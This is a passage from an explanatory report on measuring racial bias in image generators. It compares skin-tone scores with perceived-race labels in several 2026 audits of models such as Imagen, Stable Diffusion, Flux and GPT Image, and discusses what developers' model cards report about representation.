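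A more direct test would compare images of people with one Black and one White parent to images of Black people and of White people. The original data cannot provide this comparison because the list of stigmatised identities includes no "White" prompt. If the mixed group's skin was much closer to the Black group's than to the White group's, this would be evidence of a lopsided average. Skin tone alone cannot establish hypodescent, though, because hypodescent is a claim about racial classification. Researchers would also have to ask viewers what race they saw, and check whether they assigned the mixed group to the lower-status group.

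### What newer models show

These results describe old models, since Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL all date from 2022 and 2023. Newer generators differ from one another, and not all of them have followed XL in producing less varied skin tones. Balestri found mostly very light skin in GPT Image 1.5's pictures of "a person", while *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew darker and more varied skin than Imagen 4 Fast or Flux Schnell.

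Stable Diffusion models may have kept depicting Black people with very dark skin for longer than other models did. In the same 2026 audit, people whom a classifier labelled Black had an average L* of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 48.0 in Flux and 50.1 in Imagen. Stable Diffusion XL had a similar L* of 32.68 for the prompt "Black/African American", though that figure came from different prompts and methods.

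The association between dark skin and low income also persists in newer models, since all three generators that Maurya and colleagues tested are newer than XL. For most of the other stigmatised identities, the XL results give little reason to expect a strong effect in newer models, but only new measurements can show whether there is one. Repeat experiments should use several neutral prompts with many more than 50 images each, because every comparison uses those images as its baseline.

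## What skin tone leaves out, and audits that also record race

A skin-tone audit can show that a model draws poor people with darker skin, but not whether viewers would see them as Black, South Asian or Middle Eastern. Many stereotypes are about a particular racial group, so some auditors also record perceived race. Two audits from 2026 measured skin tone and perceived race on the same images, and in each audit the choice of measure changed how the models compared.

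### What viewers notice besides skin

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) describes race as a social construct based on physical characteristics such as skin colour, hair texture and facial features. By that definition, skin tone is only one of the cues. Clothes also influence which race viewers perceive, as Freeman and colleagues found with suits and janitors' uniforms, and a name in a caption can suggest a race too.

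The other cues matter most for groups whose skin tones overlap. Many East Asian and White people have equally light skin. If a model stopped drawing East Asian people and drew White people of the same lightness instead, a lightness score would not change. Measuring hue would help a little, since most of the Asian participants in the Chicago Face Database had yellower skin. But warm lighting can also make skin look yellower.

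Naik and Nushi found a case of this kind when they put racial words in their prompts for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The prompt "East Asian garbage collector" produced images of mostly Southeast Asian-looking people, and "black mail carrier" produced images of White people. A skin-tone measurement would probably catch the second mistake but not the first. Race labels are not very reliable for the first either, since Khan and Fu's classifiers often disagreed about Filipino faces.

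Skin tone can also merge stereotypes about different groups. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for criminals and poor people, their classifier labelled most of the people in the images Black. For terrorists, the most common label was Middle Eastern. The classifier labelled janitors mostly Black and garbage collectors mostly Middle Eastern. A skin-tone audit would probably have recorded darker skin for all five prompts. It would have missed that the model linked one group with terrorism and another with crime and poverty.

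A developer who used a skin-tone score as a target could make this worse, because the model could meet the target by drawing the same bearded man in traditional dress in ten skin tones. Image generators can vary skin separately from other features, as Bianchi and colleagues saw when Stable Diffusion gave a "white poor person" blue eyes but kept the darker skin. An even spread of skin tones therefore does not guarantee more varied faces, hair or clothes.

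Race labels also miss some kinds of bias. Naik and Nushi prompted DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion with "Office in Ethiopia" and compared the results with those of an image search. Both models made the country look poorer than the search results did. An audit that only describes people would miss this, whether it recorded race or skin tone.

### What skin tone was meant to measure

Defenders of measuring skin tone can reply that nobody meant it to stand for race. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because it is relevant to face analysis. Hanna and colleagues welcome measures of visible traits but warn researchers not to treat those traits as race.

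This is a good reply to the complaint that skin tone gets people's race wrong. If East Asian and White people receive the same score, that isn't a problem for a researcher studying colorism, who is asking how the model treats light and dark skin. But the reply doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a model leaves out a racial group. It also depends on auditors keeping skin tone and race separate. Wang and Specia, as well as He and colleagues, failed to do this when they reported changes in skin tone as reductions in ethnic or racial bias.

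### Official statistics and discrimination law

Race labels also have the practical advantage that they can be compared with government statistics. Naik and Nushi used US labour statistics as a reference for 43 occupations. DALL-E 2 generated no Black workers in 72% of the occupations they examined, and Stable Diffusion generated none in 37%. If they had measured only skin tone, they could have reported that dark skin was rare in images of these jobs, but they could not have used the labour statistics to judge how common it should be.

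The official categories fit pictures poorly in some ways. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher and colleagues sort people into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and "other". They acknowledge that "Hispanic" refers to linguistic origin and that Hispanic people can have any appearance. They put Native Americans and Pacific Islanders in "other" because general-purpose classifiers are less reliable for these groups.

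Discrimination law is another reason to record race. Courts and regulators have long used racial statistics as evidence, and Mucher and colleagues wanted an audit that a public school or other institution could use when choosing an image generator. The law also addresses skin tone, since Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act that covers employment, lists colour separately from race.

They think an audit that simply counted races would be legally risky for the institution using it. In a 2023 case about university admissions, the Supreme Court described racial balancing, which means adjusting numbers to mirror the surrounding population, as "patently unconstitutional". If a public institution required an AI company to meet racial targets, the company might also argue that the government was forcing it to express a message.

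Their solution is to write prompts with proxies, details that do not mention race but are correlated with it. They chose occupations, places and surnames because all three have precedents in American law. Bias against "ethnic" names can be evidence of discrimination in hiring, and a lender who refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods may be discriminating by race. Courts also examine oddly shaped electoral districts that separate minority neighbourhoods from others.

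The prompts avoid race, but the audit still classifies every picture by race. Mucher and colleagues argue that classifying people to investigate discrimination differs from classifying them to hand out benefits. They point out that courts accept tests for housing discrimination and that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The argument is reasonable, but none of the cases they cite involves an image generator, so it is hard to know how a court would respond.

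### Two models that both drew White people

Balestrio's audit shows what an auditor could miss by recording only race. He used the program DeepFace, which labelled about 97% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's images and 96% of those in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's as White, so by this measure the two models showed almost equally little variety. Most of the other people in GPT's images were labelled Black, while those in Gemini's were all labelled Latino (42) or Middle Eastern (23).

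The two models differed much more in skin tone. About four GPT images matched Fitzpatrick type IV or darker, compared with about 245 Gemini images. DeepFace labelled 65 of Gemini's people as something other than White, so at least 180 of the people it labelled White had skin of type IV or darker.

Some of these people may look like White people with a tan, while others may look Latino or Middle Eastern to human viewers. Others may have fairly light skin that measured as darker because of make-up or lighting. Balestrio did not compare DeepFace's labels with human ones, so the finding that about 96% of Gemini's people were White is less certain than the large number of images makes it seem.

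Balestrio also says that Gemini's skin tones were more varied, but this depends on the scale. The table shows the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, and a higher number means more variation.

| Prompt | GPT, Monk scale | Gemini, Monk scale | GPT, PERLA scale | Gemini, PERLA scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| "a person" | 1.48 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
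| "an individual" | 1.38 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| "someone" | 1.45 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Skin tones varied more in Gemini's images than in GPT's for all four prompts on the PERLA scale, but for only one on the Monk scale. This is probably because Monk's colours are unevenly spaced, which could spread GPT's pale faces over several steps but put many of Gemini's medium-toned faces on step 5. Gemini's skin tones also varied more on the Fitzpatrick scale, so Balestrio's conclusion is probably right, although his Monk scores do little to support it.

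### Correcting for light

A generated portrait often has warm, cinematic lighting, which would make the skin measure darker or yellower than it looks to a viewer. Balestrio corrected for this in two stages. The program first adjusted the contrast of each part of the picture by spreading out its lightness values, up to a limit. This can exaggerate the texture of a face, so he averaged the adjusted picture with the original.

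The second stage was the background correction, which makes the brightest pixels outside the face neutral. Suppose those pixels have red, green and blue values of 250, 240 and 210, a slightly yellow white. To make them neutral, the program would raise green by about 4% and blue by about 19% throughout the picture. A patch of skin with values of 200, 150 and 110 would become 200, 156 and 131, which is a little lighter and noticeably less yellow.

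The contrast adjustment and the colour correction could both affect the comparison between the models. The first depends on what surrounds the skin and the second on the background, so the same face could get different scores in front of a white studio wall and in a sunlit street. If one model generated more studio scenes and the other more street scenes, some of the difference in measured skin tone would come from the scenery. Balestrio writes that the colour correction mattered because warm light darkened the raw measurements, but he gives no figures for the uncorrected images, so it is hard to tell how much of the result depends on the correction.

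### How much make-up could explain

The blush and warm-toned make-up that Balestrio noticed on women could also have made the people in Gemini's images seem darker on average, since 94% of them were women, compared with 29% in GPT's.

His own results suggest that make-up was not the main reason. GPT drew almost only men for "a human being" (99%) but mostly women for "someone" (73%). If make-up had a large effect, the people drawn for "someone" should have measured clearly darker. Their average Monk score was slightly lighter, at 3.42 compared with 3.50, and more of them had the palest Fitzpatrick type. They were darker only on the PERLA scale, by 0.14 of a step. Gemini's people were 0.4 to 1.1 steps darker than GPT's on that scale, depending on the prompt.

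Gemini's results support the same conclusion. About 99% of the people it generated for each of the prompts "a person" and "someone" were women, but 71% of those for "a person" measured as type III or darker, compared with 31% for "someone". The share of women was nearly the same in both sets, so it can't explain the difference in skin tone.

Balestrio's method averaged only the largest groups of similar skin colours, so it may also have left out some of the blush if the blush covered only a small part of the cheeks. Foundation over the whole face would still affect the average, and Gemini may have used heavier make-up for some prompts than for others. Measuring the forehead and cheeks separately would be a simple way to check whether blush affected the results, because people rarely put it on the forehead.

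### Jobs, places and surnames

Mucher and colleagues tested faster, cheaper versions of three image generators: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. They wrote 150 prompts, 50 each for occupations, places and last names, such as "A person who works as a nurse", "A person from Baltimore" and "A person with the last name Chen". They ran every prompt 100 times through each model, producing about 45,000 images.

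For each racial group, the prompts used jobs, places and surnames in which that group was especially well represented. This makes it easier to see whether a model responds to the racial make-up of a place or a name, but as a result the 150 prompts together do not represent the US population. Every prompt ended by asking for an ID-style photo with a neutral expression and a clean background, to make the faces easier to classify and measure.

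Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can answer questions about pictures, then assigned each person to one racial category. Mucher and colleagues compared the results for each prompt with US Census Bureau figures using total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of generated people in racial category i, and qᵢ is that category's share in the census. Suppose 60% of the people with some surname are White, 30% Black, 5% Asian and 5% Hispanic, but a model draws 90% White, 5% Black, 5% Asian and no Hispanic people. The differences are 30, 25, 0 and 5 percentage points. They add up to 60, and half of that gives a distance of 0.30. This means 30% of the pictures would have to show someone of a different race to match the census.

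The average distance was 0.310 for Flux, 0.312 for Imagen and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion. With only 100 images per prompt, even a model that followed the census exactly would usually score slightly above zero by chance, but far below these averages.

Surnames gave some of the best and worst results. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", every model was within 0.1 of the census, so the models clearly use names as a clue to appearance. They were much further from the census for surnames such as "Charles", which are common among Black Americans but do not point to a particular country. Stable Diffusion's average distance for surnames was 0.523, its highest for any kind of prompt.

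### Agreement about race

To check Gemini's labels, two members of the research team classified 300 randomly chosen images. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 means complete agreement), was 0.786, and their average agreement with Gemini was only slightly lower, at 0.715. But two colleagues are a very small panel, and viewers with other backgrounds might have disagreed with both of them.

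Agreement between the two people and Gemini was much worse for the Hispanic category, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463. When they disagreed about this category, the alternative label was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. Gemini was more likely than the two people to choose "Hispanic" for someone they considered White.

Mucher and colleagues report that Imagen drew too many Hispanic people for prompts about places, but human viewers might call some of them White. If so, the model's bias towards White people was stronger than the published figures suggest. Stable Diffusion drew too few Hispanic people for all three kinds of prompt, and relabelling some of them as White would make that shortage larger.

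Skin tone is not enough to determine whether someone looks Hispanic, because Hispanic people have a wide range of skin tones. A better classifier would not fully solve the problem, because the two human raters often disagreed about this category. Their disagreement may be the most useful result to publish for Hispanic people.

### What each measure revealed

To measure skin tone, Mucher and colleagues averaged the colour of all visible skin, following Wilson and colleagues' approach. They did not correct for lighting, although the standard photo style may have made the lighting more consistent.

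| | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flux Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the census | 0.312 | 0.452 | 0.310 |
| White people, compared with the census | Too many | Too few | Too many |
| Black people, compared with the census | Too few | Too few | Too few |
| Skin tones of everyone drawn | Lightest, least varied | Darkest, most varied | In between |
| Average L* of people labelled Black | 50.1 | 31.5 | 48.0 |

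An auditor who measured only skin tone would probably consider Stable Diffusion the most inclusive of the three models, since it drew the darkest and most varied skin. But its racial mix was the furthest from that of the US population, with fewer Black, White and Hispanic people and many more Asian people than census figures would predict. Asian people were too common among its chief executives and actors but too rare among its nail technicians. Skin tone alone could not have revealed this pattern. Whether the pattern counts as bias depends on the reference population, because Asian people make up a much larger share of the world than of the United States.

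Race labels were also needed to show how much Imagen underrepresented Black people. Gemini labelled only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 people Black, or just over 1%, even though many of the prompts named places and surnames with large Black populations. Whenever the Black share in the census was above 5%, Imagen drew too few Black people. Imagen and Flux have almost the same total variation distance from the census, but that single number hides the shortfall because it does not show which groups are missing.

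The Black people in Stable Diffusion's images had far darker skin on average than those in the other two models' images, which a count of races would not have shown. A developer who looked only at the number of Black people might add more of them without noticing that nearly all of them had very dark skin.

Differences in how many Black people models draw and how light their skin is can also cancel out in an overall average. Suppose one model draws 10% of its people as Black, with a lightness of 31.5, and another draws 20% as Black, with a lightness of 48. If everyone else in both sets has a lightness of 62, the average lightness is 59.0 for the first model and 59.2 for the second, almost the same even though the second draws twice the share of Black people.

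Lighting could explain some of the gap between the models. Thong and colleagues found that relighting a face changed its lightness by up to 6 points, much less than the 16-to-19-point gap here. However, the cameras in Cook and colleagues' study differed by 23 points, and an image generator with a generally darker style could have a similar effect. Comparing Black and White people within each model would be one way to check this, because a darker style should affect both.

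Mucher and colleagues recorded both race and skin tone, so they could also look for colorism among the people labelled Black. Those people tended to have lighter skin when the prompt named an occupation than when it named a place or a surname, especially in Flux's images. Within the occupations, lighter skin was not significantly associated with higher pay. Some of the lightest averages were for nail technicians, nursing assistants and schoolteachers, jobs that people often associate with women. Gender may therefore have affected skin tone more than pay did, but testing this would require comparing men and women in the same job.

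Most people with a skin lightness below 40 were labelled Black, but many people labelled Black must have been lighter than that, given the averages for Imagen and Flux. An auditor who used very dark skin to count Black people would find most of them in Stable Diffusion's images but miss many in Imagen's and Flux's. This error would make Stable Diffusion look better by comparison, for a reason unrelated to how many Black people it generated.

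### Different skin, similar faces

Neither measure shows whether a model keeps producing the same face. To test this, Mucher and colleagues converted images into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, as Luccioni and colleagues did. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, a score based on the angle between the two lists. A score closer to 1 means the images are more alike. One set of embeddings covered the whole picture, including style and composition, and another covered only the face.

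Stable Diffusion had the most varied skin tones but also the most similar images. Its whole pictures had an average similarity of 0.614, compared with 0.592 for Imagen and 0.500 for Flux, and its faces were also the most alike. One of its pictures of "A person from Oakland" had a face similarity of 0.838 with one of "A person from Queens", on the opposite side of the country. These results support the worry that a model can vary skin colour without drawing a wider variety of people.

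Mucher and colleagues also calculated how much more similar people were to others of the same race than to people of other races. They report that Black people looked more alike than people in the other groups did in all three models' images. In Flux's images, two Black people's faces were on average 0.110 more similar than the faces of a Black person and someone of another race. For Asian people in Stable Diffusion's and Imagen's images, this gap was larger for whole pictures than for faces, so part of the similarity came from the pictures' style.

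These comparisons need a baseline. Running the same test on photographs of real people would show how much of the gap comes from the image generators. Real people of the same race also tend to share some features, and the program that produces the embeddings may be better at telling some groups' faces apart than others. If it was trained on fewer Black faces, for instance, it might rate two different Black people as more alike than a human viewer would.

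Imagen's darkest-skinned people also looked unusually alike. Those with a skin lightness below 40 had an average face similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for those between 40 and 55. But Imagen generated only 40 people that dark, and if many of them came from the same few prompts, that might explain the similarity. The stronger finding is that fewer than three in every thousand of Imagen's people had very dark skin.

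### What developers report

Developers could measure representation before they release a model, and they often describe their tests in a system card or model card. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers attempts to produce forbidden images, possible help with biological or cyber attacks, and ways of marking images as AI-generated. It does not report the race or skin tone of the people in the generated images.

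The card does include a test for hateful images. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to make the system break its rules, and 0.36% of those in the hate category led to a forbidden image that the user would have seen. This test is useful, but it doesn't measure representational bias. A system could refuse every racist request and still draw nearly every doctor with pale skin, because "a doctor" is an ordinary prompt and no single picture would break a rule.

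OpenAI has since released a newer version, Images 2.6. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the card for this version covers "model capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards, and image provenance". That list does not include representation, though a one-line summary could easily leave out a small test.

On its page for Nano Banana 2, the popular name for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind says it runs evaluations on "representation", but it does not mention race or skin tone there or give any results. By contrast, its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* gives detailed scores for visual quality, accurate infographics and which pictures people prefer, alongside those of competing models.

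Outside researchers can fill the gap only after a delay. Balestrio tested the versions available on 28 January 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists updates to the cards for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on 26 February and Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October. OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) in April and released Images 2.6 in November. Both companies have therefore released newer models since Balestrio's tests.

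A large developer should be able to afford to generate enough images for such an audit. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, or about 6,600 a second. Balestrio's entire audit used 3,200 images, about as many as those products generate in half a second.
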